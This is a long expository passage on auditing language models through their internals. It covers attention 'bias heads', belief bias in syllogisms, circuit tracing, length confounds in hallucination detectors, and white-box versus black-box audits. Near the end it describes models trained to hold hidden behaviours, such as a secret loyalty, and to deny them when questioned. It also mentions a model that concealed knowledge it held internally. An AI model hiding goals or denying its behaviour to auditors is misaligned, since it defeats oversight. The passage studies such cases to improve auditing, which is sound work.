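In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Seefat Alam repeated the procedure in November 2026 on the same two models. Alam used 60 questions to find the heads, a persona that encouraged the models to take sides, and written rules instead of the judge model. Alam found the same behaviour that Han and colleagues had started from. Qwen gave unfair answers 80.0% of the time when it replied directly and 22.5% when it reasoned. Llama gave them 77.8% of the time when it replied directly and 16.7% when it reasoned.

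The unfair answers were also shorter than the fair ones. A model can pick a group in a few words, but when it declines to pick one, it usually explains why. Qwen's unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and its fair ones 104.8. A head that is simply more active in short answers would therefore look like a bias head.

To test this, Alam made two maps, each with one number per head. The fairness map was each head's score on unfair answers minus its score on fair ones. The length map used the same scores but ignored the labels, and subtracted each head's score on short answers from its score on long ones. The two maps correlated at −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama. The correlation is negative because the unfair answers were the short ones. On Qwen, nine of the ten heads at the top of the fairness map were also among the ten that scored highest on short answers relative to long ones.

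Noise could not explain the match, because fairness maps from two halves of the data agreed closely and shuffling the labels removed that agreement. Scoring only the first 12 tokens of every answer barely weakened the correlation, so the match did not come only from the number of tokens the formula averaged over. With a milder persona and direct answers only, the correlation on Qwen reached −0.970. Taken alone, these results suggest that the bias heads were really length heads.

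### An experiment that separated length from the label

All this evidence came from answers that were nearly always either short and unfair or long and fair. Alam therefore asked Qwen the same 60 questions with two extra prompts, one to state a choice and then explain in detail, and the other to answer in one short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, both previously scarce. Alam kept the same ten heads and predicted that their scores would follow length, not the label.

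Over all 220 answers that could take a label, the scores did seem to follow length, with a correlation of −0.758. Within each prompt, the picture was different:

| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

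The scores' link with the label is positive under every prompt, while their link with length changes sign. Under the short-sentence prompt, length explained 1% of the variance in the scores. Those answers averaged only ten tokens, and length cannot explain much when it hardly varies, so this result is less decisive than Alam claims. The pattern across prompts is a stronger argument against length. With length and label held constant, scores were high for the shortest answers, low for the detailed ones and high again for step-by-step reasoning, which produced the longest answers. If the head responded to length, its scores would not fall and then rise as answers got longer.

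The choice among the four prompts was the best predictor of a head's score. It alone explained 64% of the variance, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the label. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The prompts differ in wording, format and the position of the instruction, and Alam's design cannot separate these effects. Even so, the result is a problem for auditors, because a score meant to measure bias depends more on the choice of prompt than on whether the answer was unfair.

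### Unfair answers and answers that name a group

Rejecting length does not show that the heads track bias. Within each prompt the scores still rose with the "unfair" label, but the labelling rule calls an answer unfair only if it names a group. The counts for the short-sentence prompt were:

| Label | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The zero is there by definition. The 12 are there because short refusals tend to deny that the trait depends on gender or race at all, without mentioning men or women. The φ coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no variables match, with 1 for a perfect match:

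φ = (47 × 12 − 0 × 1) / √(47 × 13 × 48 × 12) = 564 / 593 = 0.95

The label and the naming of a group disagree on only one answer out of 60, so no statistical analysis can separate them. Length and the naming of a group together explained 53% of the variance in the scores, length and the label explained 55%, and all three explained 56%. A head that helps the model write the word "women" would get almost the same score as a head that makes it prefer one group to the other.

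This also undermines the usual check, because the method uses the same kind of label to select the heads and to evaluate the result. Suppose the label measures whether an answer names a group. The method then masks heads that help to name groups and counts the resulting drop in answers that name groups as a drop in bias. Using different questions for selection and testing, as Han and colleagues did, does not help, since the label still measures the same thing. The formula is also circular, to a lesser degree, because the reference direction r comes from the answer, so each head is compared with a target that it helped to produce.

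Yang and colleagues recognized this danger in 2023. They had used their first bias measure both to score the heads and to evaluate the masking, so they added the second to rule out a "tautological" result. Alam criticizes later methods for dropping this precaution. That is a little unfair to DiffHeads, because the version published in 2026 adds a test on a separate bias benchmark, BBQ. Alam does not discuss that test.

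### Masking the heads again

A score can be hard to interpret and still pick out heads that matter, so Alam also masked them. Han and colleagues had not stated how many heads to take, or in which layer to define the reference direction. Alam compared the top 20 heads on each list, which left ten to mask, and tried two readings of the reference direction: one from the model's final layer, the other from the same layer as the head. The two readings gave sets with only two heads in common. On 80 new questions, the results were:

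| Model and reading | Unfair before masking | Unfair after masking | Unclassifiable answers after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen, same layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 of 80 |
| Llama, same layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 of 80 |
| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 of 80 |

Unfairness rose in the first three rows, though only the 11-point rise on Qwen was statistically significant. Alam rejected the apparent improvement in the fourth row because almost a third of the answers were unusable. No set of heads reliably reduced unfairness. Changing the prompt reduced it far more. On another set of questions, dropping the persona cut Qwen's unfairness rate from 96.7% to 18.0%.

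A null result like this is weak evidence if the mask was not working. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that one natural way to code the mask does not remove a head, because it zeroes part of the layer's output after the model has mixed the heads. In GPT-2 Small, the effects it gave for individual heads correlated at only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Alam placed the mask at the correct point but still had to discard two runs in which it had silently switched off, which produces the same numbers as a real absence of effect. The later runs therefore included a check that masking changed the model's predictions. Alam also masked a different set of heads, chosen with the same scores, and this changed the answers consistently on both models, so the pipeline could detect an effect.

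As a control, Alam masked ten sets of randomly chosen heads in each model, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Among the sets that did not break the model, unfairness rates varied surprisingly widely, from 0.641 to 1.000 on Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 on Llama. A researcher who tried only one random set could have concluded that random masking reduces bias, increases it or has no effect. Han and colleagues based their remark that random masking may amplify unfairness on this kind of baseline.

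The same ranges are also evidence for DiffHeads. The largest drop from a usable random set of heads was about 12 points on Qwen and 10 on Llama, whereas Han and colleagues report a drop of 29 points on Llama with one-turn questions. A lucky choice of heads probably can't explain a drop that large. Their result may depend on a detail of the procedure that Alam had to guess, or on the judge.

### Broken output that counts as fair

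Masking too much, or the wrong heads, can make a model write nonsense, which rarely expresses a stereotype. Suppose a model gives 60 unfair answers and 20 fair ones, so 75% are unfair. Masking then turns 30 of the unfair answers into nonsense and makes none of them fair. If an auditor counts nonsense as fair, the unfair share falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If the auditor leaves nonsense out, the share still falls, to 30 out of 50, or 60%.

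Something like this probably explains the apparent gain of 0.127 in the last row of the table above. Of Llama's 80 answers, 25 (31%) were unclassifiable. Of the other 55, 32 were unfair, which gives the rate of 58.2%. If all 25 unclassifiable answers were in fact unfair, the true rate would be 57 out of 80, or 71%, and masking would have changed nothing.

In an earlier test on Qwen, masking one random set of heads produced faults such as "People from the the north" in 34 of 100 answers, up from none. The labelling rules had classified some of this faulty text as declining to choose. When Alam removed the faulty answers, the apparent improvement disappeared.

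Pruning heads can lower a model's bias score by making its output meaningless. *Attention Pruning* (2025), which describes a search for sets of heads whose removal lowers gender bias without damaging the model, notes that meaningless text has low bias by default. In the small model GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads produced the lowest bias score of any method, 0.168 against 0.399 for the intact model, but it raised perplexity, where lower is better, from 36 to about 54 million. The search avoids such results by penalising high perplexity. However, it measures perplexity on Wikipedia text, and a model can predict that text well and still give incoherent answers to the bias questions.

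### How much weight the re-examination can bear

Alam used 60 questions to find heads, while Han and colleagues used 2,516. The two halves of Alam's data agreed closely, so the map was probably not just noise, but a different set of questions could still have led to different heads. Both models were small (seven and eight billion parameters), and Alam ran them compressed to four bits per weight, which has an unknown effect on head scores.

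The labels are another weak point. Only Alam checked them by hand, agreeing with the rules on 87% of 120 answers. The rules read only the first 250 characters of an answer, and masking more than doubled the average length, so they missed more of the text in the masked answers. Correcting for this makes the masked models look worse, but the correction is based on only a few answers. Many step-by-step answers could not be labeled (20 of 60 on Qwen and 24 of 60 on Llama), which leaves half of the original contrast poorly tested.

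The length experiment used one model, and the figure of 0.95 comes from one prompt. The label and the naming of a group may overlap less where refusals are longer, because a long refusal has more room to mention both groups. Alam accepts that the study cannot fully distinguish a method that does not replicate from a replication too small to find the effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that DiffHeads' scores measure bias, but weaker reason to think that masking the heads never helps.

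### Why paired sentences solve only half of the problem

Many head scores, including Jahan's, come from paired sentences, such as a "he" and a "she" version, rather than free answers. Because the model writes no free answer, a head cannot score highly just by being active in short replies.

The labelling problem remains, and is in a way worse, because the female version of such a pair is by construction the version that contains *she*. A head that tracks pronouns for ordinary grammar will react to the swap just as a head that encodes a stereotype about nurses would. Jahan concedes that the method assumes both pronouns should get similar scores, which is wrong whenever the sentence makes one of them correct.

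To help tell whether a head is responding to a stereotype or just to the pronoun, an auditor can swap "he" and "she" in a sentence about a nurse and in one about a visitor. If the head reacts equally strongly to both swaps, it is probably following the pronoun. If it reacts more strongly in the nurse sentence, only the extra reaction might reflect stereotyping.

The bank's auditor has an easier task, because the model chooses between two fixed words, "Good" and "Bad". The logit difference does not depend on how long an answer is or whether it mentions women. Alam suggests scoring fixed answers like this as one way to repair the method.

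### Four checks for any head score

Alam recommends four checks, none of which is standard in studies of this kind:

1. Build a control map. Sort the same answers by something other than the bias label, such as their length, and see whether the same heads come out on top. If the auditor has saved each head's score for each answer, this takes no further runs of the model.
2. Mask at least ten random sets of heads, matched to the chosen set in number and layer, and report the whole range of results. Ten is on the low side. By the formula that Huang uses, p = (k + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of random sets and k is how many of them do at least as well as the chosen one. With ten sets, p cannot fall below 1/11, or 0.09, so it takes at least 19 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Huang drew 1,000 sets cheaply by averaging the effects of heads ablated one at a time, but that misses any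 change that appears only when several heads go together.
3. Screen for broken text in the answers to the bias questions themselves, and state how the unfairness rate treats answers that fit neither label. Alam left them out of the rate and discarded any run in which they exceeded 20%.
4. If a control map turns up a rival explanation, run an experiment that separates it from bias. Alam added this check after the length explanation failed, because a correlation can show that a score is mixed up with something else but not what that something is. If the women who apply to the bank tend to write shorter letters, the auditor should write long letters for women and short ones for men, and see which of the two the heads follow.

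## Tracing logical failures to heads and paths

Logical failures are easier to label than bias because an argument's validity depends only on its form. The auditor doesn't need a judge model or a rule about which words count as unfair. It is harder to tell whether a model that answered correctly followed the logic or relied on how believable the conclusion was.

### The same argument in letters and in words

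A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion. In one common valid form, all A are B, all B are C, and therefore all A are C. B is the middle term, which links the premises and drops out of the conclusion. To separate logic from belief, researchers keep the form and change the content. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas use three versions:

- letters, as above
- believable content: all men are humans, all humans are mortal, therefore all men are mortal
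- unbelievable content: all pilots are people, all people are blond, therefore all pilots are blond

All three are equally valid. Belief bias, also called the content effect, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. Humans show this bias too.

A model that calls every argument valid would get all the valid ones right, so a test of belief bias needs invalid arguments too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) therefore uses 1,280 valid and invalid syllogisms, half with conclusions that are true in the real world and half with false ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, an open chat model, judged validity correctly when it had to answer directly.

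| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Their score averages the advantage that belief gives in each row:

content effect = ½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points, or 0.348

A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means it determines every answer. When the model reasoned step by step first, the score fell to 0.096. For the newer Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014. An auditor should therefore test a model in the mode the bank uses, since turning off written reasoning to save money may bring the bias back.

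The most recent large comparison comes from a task on syllogisms in 12 languages at the 2026 edition of SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions. In one item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

Many entrants reduced the bias by removing the arguments' content or by making the judgement outside the language model. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) converted each English syllogism to its logical form, looked the form up in a table of the 24 classically valid ones, and got a perfect score. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also describes reducing arguments to their structure. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, still used a seven-billion-parameter model to make the judgement, but trained it on arguments with placeholders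 instead of real things. It reached 96.34% accuracy.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, with and without a theorem prover. On English validation items, the model alone was 84.17% accurate, with a content effect of 14.67 points. When it only translated the sentences into logical formulas and the theorem prover judged them, accuracy rose to 95.83% and the content effect fell to 2.28 points. When the model judged the formulas itself, it did worse than without formulas, with 79.22% accuracy and a content effect of 20.21 points. The formulas still contained names such as "electronicdevice", so the notation had not removed the content.

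Kartáč and colleagues also show that an unbiased system would rarely score zero in this competition. SemEval's measure averages the sizes of accuracy gaps and ignores their direction, so random errors always push it up. For a system that is equally accurate on all four kinds of argument, the expected score in percentage points is about

200 × √( a(1 − a) / (πN) )

where a is the accuracy and N is the number of items of each kind. The English test had 191 items, or about 48 of each kind, so an unbiased system with 98% accuracy should expect a score of about 2.3. Only four entries in the English validity task had a content effect clearly above what chance would produce.

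### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium

Behavioural tests like these show that belief affects the answer but not where in the model it does so. Kim and colleagues looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 Small with 24 layers of 16 heads. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured

δ = logit(C) − logit(B)

A positive δ means the model prefers the intended conclusion to the middle term. The study used 90 prompts of each kind (letters, believable and unbelievable) and altered them in two ways before patching.

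The first alteration changes only the second B, giving "All A are B. All D are C." The premises no longer connect, so C doesn't follow. The researchers then copy in a head's output from the original prompt. If this restores C's lead, the head must respond to the link between the premises. Heads 11.10 and 19.1 stood out in this test.

The second alteration replaces every letter, as in "All F are G. All G are H.", but the scores measured are still those of C and B. Both runs have the same form, so this patch finds heads that carry particular letters. Restoring a head that carries C raises δ, and restoring one that carries B lowers it.

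Kim and colleagues combined these results with path patching and attention patterns into a four-step account:

1. **Repeat the first premise.** At the last token, early heads such as 9.9 and 12.1 find the previous "A are" and copy what came next, which is B. If nothing else happened, the model would answer B.
2. **Gather the repeated term.** At the second B, heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 attend to the token just after the first B. These are induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token and read from the token after it. They pick up the information that B has occurred before.
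3. **Suppress it.** At the position of C, head 11.10 reads from the second B and writes a vector that lowers B's score.
4. **Move the answer.** Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 carry information from C's position to the last token, where C overtakes B. Head 19.1 helps by suppressing B further.

The evidence for the third step comes from head 11.10's matrices. Multiplying them by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits gives a table of how attending to each of the 26 letters changes the score of every letter. The diagonal of this table is clearly negative, so the head lowers the score of whichever letter it attends to.

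The circuit therefore works by correcting a bad first guess, and it shows no sign of using a general rule such as "if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C". The bad guess, "all A are B", repeats the first premise, so it follows from the premises, as does "all A are C", and is not a logical failure. The logit difference measures whether the model draws the new conclusion or repeats a premise, and the experiment provides no evidence about how the model would treat an invalid argument.

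### How well the circuit explains the answers

To test whether the circuit was necessary, Kim and colleagues mean-ablated its heads one after another, and δ fell. To test whether it was sufficient, they mean-ablated all the other heads and added the circuit's heads back. The circuit passed both tests with letters, and it still passed when they replaced the letters with numbers or "All … are" with "Each … is".

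When the arguments used words, the circuit was still necessary. It also recovered much of the original performance on believable arguments, but not on unbelievable ones. The model must therefore use other heads for unbelievable arguments, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these heads carry world knowledge that contaminates the reasoning.

They tested this by changing each argument's subject. In the argument about men, humans and mortality, "men" should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". Changing the subject lowered δ by an average of 0.66 when the arguments used words, but by 0.00 when they used letters. The drop with words varied a lot between arguments (the reported spread is 1.27), but the average over 90 arguments is about five standard errors from zero, so it is probably not noise.

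This is good evidence that word meanings affect the answer, but weaker evidence about which heads are responsible. A simple association between "men" and "mortal" could produce the drop, and the test doesn't locate that association in any head. The believable and unbelievable arguments also used different words, with 70 distinct middle terms in one set and only 35 in the other, so something other than believability could explain part of the difference in recovery. Using the same words in both sets, in a different order, would be a better comparison.

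Kim and colleagues then tried the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. They report that it is necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model reaches at least 60% accuracy. Only four forms meet that condition:

| Form | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some B are A, all B are C, so some A are C | 84% | yes | yes |
| All B are A, some B are C, so some A are C | 68% | yes | yes |
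| All B are A, some C are B, so some A are C | 68% | yes | yes |
| All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C | 67% | yes | yes |
| All A are B, no B are C, so no A are C | 59% | yes | no |
| Some A are B, all B are C, so some A are C | 43% | yes | yes |

The other nine forms had accuracies from 4% to 53%, and the circuit was not sufficient for any of them. The last row of the table suggests a better rule than the 60% threshold. The circuit is sufficient for all five forms without "no" or "not", including one that the model usually gets wrong, and for none of the ten forms with either word. It looks like a mechanism for linking affirmative sentences, so an auditor should not expect it to explain how a model handles a lending policy full of exceptions.

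GPT-2 Medium gets 67% on the form that Kim and colleagues used to find the circuit, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The mapped circuits come from models far weaker than those of late 2026, which prove research-level theorems, so a bank's model may well have a different mechanism.

The mechanism varies even among small models. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern of suppression in Llama-3.2-1B, which answered all the letter prompts correctly, and in Pythia-1B, which answered only 30% correctly. A model can therefore show the expected pattern and still answer wrongly. Qwen2.5-1.5B also answered all the letter prompts correctly, but it suppresses the middle term at the last token instead of at C. An auditor who looked for suppression only where GPT-2 does it would have missed it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reasons better than GPT-2.

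### Validity and plausibility in the residual stream

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for belief bias in the residual stream instead of in individual heads. They studied ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last token before the answer over the arguments that a model labeled valid, and subtracted the average over those it labeled invalid. The difference is that layer's validity direction. They built a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether each conclusion alone was true or false.

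In late layers, adding or subtracting the validity direction flipped nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's judgements of validity. The plausibility direction did the same for judgements of truth. Each direction could also flip the other kind of judgement, so steering the model towards "true" could make it call an invalid argument valid.

The directions for validity and plausibility also overlapped. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. In the same models, the similarity for two unrelated yes-or-no concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13. Across models and prompts, more overlap was associated with a larger content effect.

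The way they built the directions may explain part of that relationship. They sorted arguments by the model's own answers, and a biased model calls more of the believable ones valid. The accuracies in the first table above imply that about 69% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had true conclusions, against about 35% of those it called invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's would then leave some plausibility in the validity direction even if the model represented the two concepts separately. This can't explain all of the overlap, though, because it was about as large when the models reasoned step by step and belief hardly affected their answers.

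If the directions overlap just as much when the bias is nearly gone, the overlap may indicate a risk of belief bias, but an auditor can't conclude from it that a model has this bias in the mode the bank uses.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias directly. They subtracted the average residual stream in the truth task from the average in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the result at layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. The mistakes were spread more evenly between believable and unbelievable arguments, but there were almost as many as before, which an auditor who reported only the content effect would miss.

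Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the whole residual stream, so their results don't show which components mix validity with plausibility. That is the main problem for an audit that checks only heads, because every head on the auditor's list could pass on the argument's form correctly while a feed-forward layer adds information about the conclusion's plausibility. Many heads could also each add a little of this information, with no single contribution large enough to stand out.

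The auditor can check by measuring how far each component's output shifts the residual stream along the plausibility direction. Suppose an unbelievable conclusion produces a shift of −10, with −3 coming from all the heads together and −7 from the feed-forward layers. An auditor who checked only the heads would miss more than two-thirds of the direct contribution. The −3 can also understate the heads' role, because some of them may have supplied the information that the feed-forward layers used.

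### Spotting a faulty step from inside

The studies above start with a known type of failure and look for its cause. Another approach is to train a detector to recognise faulty reasoning from the model's internal values. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B as it solved problems step by step.

They replaced each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer using only a few active features, many of which people can interpret. For each reasoning step, they traced which tokens and features influenced the output and drew the result as a graph. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

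The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random faulty step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The third column of figures shows how many correct steps the detector would flag when set to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

| Problems | AUROC, graph method | AUROC, best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
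| True-or-false logic expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| School mathematics in words | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The graph method beat every alternative the researchers tried, including simple classifiers trained on the residual stream. But only 0.2% of the steps in the logic problems were faulty. To catch 190 of the 200 faulty steps in every 100,000, an auditor would also have to check about 79,000 correct ones.

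The detector also transferred badly between tasks. It scored 57.0% on the school problems after training on arithmetic, and 45.8% on logic, which is worse than guessing, after training on the school problems. It did much better when trained on all three together, scoring 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on the school problems. A bank could not expect a detector trained on arithmetic to work on arguments about credit policy.

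In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The detector flagged this step, and the researchers traced the error to a feature in the last layer that is linked to multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. They also corrected another error by strengthening a feature. These results support a causal explanation of the two errors, but not of reasoning errors in general.

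The nodes in these graphs are tokens, features and outputs, so attention heads appear only as part of the connections between nodes. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker. In an audit, it is better suited to investigating a few errors the auditor has already found.

### Length as a hidden signal

Detectors that use attention alone need less compute, but most recent ones detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) rather than invalid arguments. Their results still matter here because a detector of faulty reasoning could make the same mistake.

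In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) treated each head's attention pattern as a network and measured how easily information could flow through it. Too little flow suggests a bottleneck, with attention concentrated on a few tokens, and too much suggests that attention is spread too thinly. Before testing these measures, they checked how well response length alone detected hallucinations. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval (a set of true and hallucinated answers), 0.74 on MedHallu (a medical set) and 0.56 on TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions).

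A detector could therefore look excellent on HaluEval just by responding to length. Dahlem and colleagues controlled for this in three steps:

1. Sort the answers into groups of similar length, each with at least 25 pairs of a true and a hallucinated answer.
2. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the detector's score from length, and keep only what the line doesn't explain.
3. Calculate the AUROC within each group and average the results, giving more weight to groups with more pairs.

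Under this procedure, the score for length alone dropped to about 0.5. Ignoring length had inflated some scores by as much as 0.28. The flow measures still scored 0.62 to 0.84, so attention carries some information about hallucination beyond what length provides.

Those figures don't measure how accurate a working detector would be, because Dahlem and colleagues used the correct labels to decide whether a high or a low value should count as suspicious. Hallucinated answers tended to show bottlenecks on HaluEval and diffuse attention on MedHallu, so a detector set up on one would tend to flag non-hallucinated answers on the other. In HaluEval, the shortest answers were almost never hallucinated and the longest almost always were, so there are few hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers of similar length to compare.

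Others have found the same kind of problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors. *HaloProbe* (2026) studied models that describe images, comparing words at the same position in the description. It found that models often paid as much or more attention to the image when naming invented objects as when naming real ones. This goes against the common assumption that a model pays less attention to the image when it mentions an object that isn't there.

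More elaborate mathematics doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. One family of detectors uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how a network is connected. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when tokens can't attend to later ones, the matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are just its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue measures how much attention a token receives minus how much it gives itself. Dahlem and colleagues add that these features depend on position and length.

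*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) summarises each head with a fixed set of percentiles so that longer answers don't produce more features, but the percentile values could still change with length. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) replaces the Laplacian with another matrix and gets competitive, though not always better, results.

Dahlem and colleagues also prove that many of these detectors give the same score if one swaps the rows and columns of the matrix they analyse, which reverses the direction of every connection. Such a score can show that information flows poorly, but not which token read from which. An auditor needs that information to claim that a conclusion drew on the second premise.

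Length accounts for much of the signal in hallucination detection, although it did not explain the bias heads that Alam tested. Auditors can't tell in advance whether length explains a detector's results, so they should check this for any detector of faulty reasoning. Invalid arguments might produce longer explanations, for example, because the model has more to work through.

### An audit check for belief bias

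Suppose a bank's model is meant to apply written lending rules, and the auditor wants to know whether it follows them even when the result is surprising. The check could have four parts.

1. **Reference items.** Write each form of argument in letters, with believable content and with unbelievable content, and include invalid forms as well as valid ones. A believable valid item might be: "All applicants with a recent default are high risk. All high-risk applicants are rated Bad. Therefore, all applicants with a recent default are rated Bad." Replacing "a recent default" with "a perfect payment record" makes it unbelievable but leaves it valid. Have a theorem prover confirm the labels. In the competition's validation data, Kartáč and colleagues traced ten of their system's 21 apparent errors to wrong labels.
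2. **Expected path.** Use half of the letter items to find the heads and paths that the model relies on to tell valid from invalid arguments. Write these down before testing anything else. GPT-2's head numbers are no use here, and its circuit completes a sentence, which is a different task from judging an argument.
3. **Intervention.** On the other half, change the second middle term so that a valid argument becomes invalid. Then restore the original values along the expected path and measure how much of the logit difference between "valid" and "invalid" returns. Compare this with at least 19 matched random controls. Repeat the test on the believable and unbelievable items. Finally, copy the path's values from a believable item into an unbelievable one of the same form. If the path carries only the form, the logit difference should hardly move.
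4. **Pass mark.** Agree on the thresholds in advance. For example, the model might have to reach 95% accuracy on each kind of argument and show a content effect that is reliably below 5 points. The path might have to restore at least 80% of the logit difference on letters, beat all the random controls, and do no more than 10 points worse on unbelievable items.

These thresholds are only illustrations, but the one for the content effect determines how many items are needed. With the signed score of Bertolazzi and colleagues, chance errors cancel out on average, and the standard error is roughly √(a(1 − a)/N) for accuracy a and N items of each kind. At 95% accuracy with 48 items of each kind, the standard error is 3.1 points and the margin of error is about 6 points, so even a model with no measured bias could not pass. With 400 of each kind, the standard error is 1.1 points, and a model with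 a measured content effect of up to about 2.9 points would pass. The real uncertainty is larger if many items reuse the same few forms and words.

The auditor should report the behavioural and internal results separately. A model that answers correctly but fails the path test has not shown a logical failure. The auditor may have identified the wrong path, or the model may use several. If the answers show belief bias but the path works equally well on all three kinds of content, the cause is probably elsewhere, and the feed-forward layers are a sensible place to look next.

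The check works best when the model answers in one step. If it writes out its reasoning first, information from the premises can reach the answer through hundreds or thousands of generated tokens, and the route may differ between runs. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues chose an ordinary chat model over a more advanced reasoning model because searching and backtracking obscure the individual steps. For a model that reasons at length, the auditor can still run all of the behavioural half of the check but can trace paths only through single steps.

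## What access to a model's internals adds to outside testing

An auditor can run the behavioural half of the belief-bias check, and the paired-application test for gender, just by sending inputs and reading outputs. Work on attention heads also requires access to the model's internal values, which developers are often reluctant to share. Whatever the law allows, an auditor should be able to explain what this access would reveal before insisting on it.

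### The argument for white-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside testing is too weak on its own. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also lets the auditor read and change the model's internal values.

Their main point is that one biased decision on a pair of applications proves that the fault exists, but no number of unbiased decisions can rule it out, because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who learns those guesses can train the model to pass the tests and leave the fault in place. A black-box auditor also can't test parts of the system separately, so a filter on the outputs may hide what the model itself does.

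White-box access allows stronger searches for failures, because gradients show which changes to an input would do the most damage. It also offers a different kind of evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal values whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than many harmless answers.

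For the bank, the equivalent would be showing that no information about gender reaches the last token. But finding gender there would show very little. The Bank of England researchers' model carried a signal of race but approved both groups at the same rate. A classifier that finds nothing may also just be a poor classifier. Large models also retain a lot of information. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to tell a user her gender while its internal values strongly indicated "female".

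### Do auditors with more access do better?

Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not test whether auditors who have them reach better conclusions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and submitted ten guesses.

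With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. On the easier models, white-box tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they made the agent slightly less successful. In one case, a tool that lists active internal features raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

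This counts against the idea that more access automatically makes a better audit. It says less about inspecting attention, because none of the tools patched attention heads, and the agent was looking for an unknown behaviour, whereas the bank's auditor already knows to look for gender. Some of the successful black-box tools also need control over the exact text the model continues, which an ordinary chat service may not offer.

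*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports an even better result from outside testing. Liu and Yang trained models on data from stroke patients and planted one flaw, such as underestimating a particular subgroup's risk, in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also wrote a formula to imitate each model. For two neural networks, giving GPT-6 Astra the weights improved the formula's fit only from 0.947 to 0.951, where 1 is perfect.

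The agent also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the planned check. Most of those described something real but small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. These models had only 25 inputs, so the agent could vary each one systematically. A letter from a loan applicant has no such list of inputs, so looking inside the model might be more useful there.

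### Changing gender inside the model

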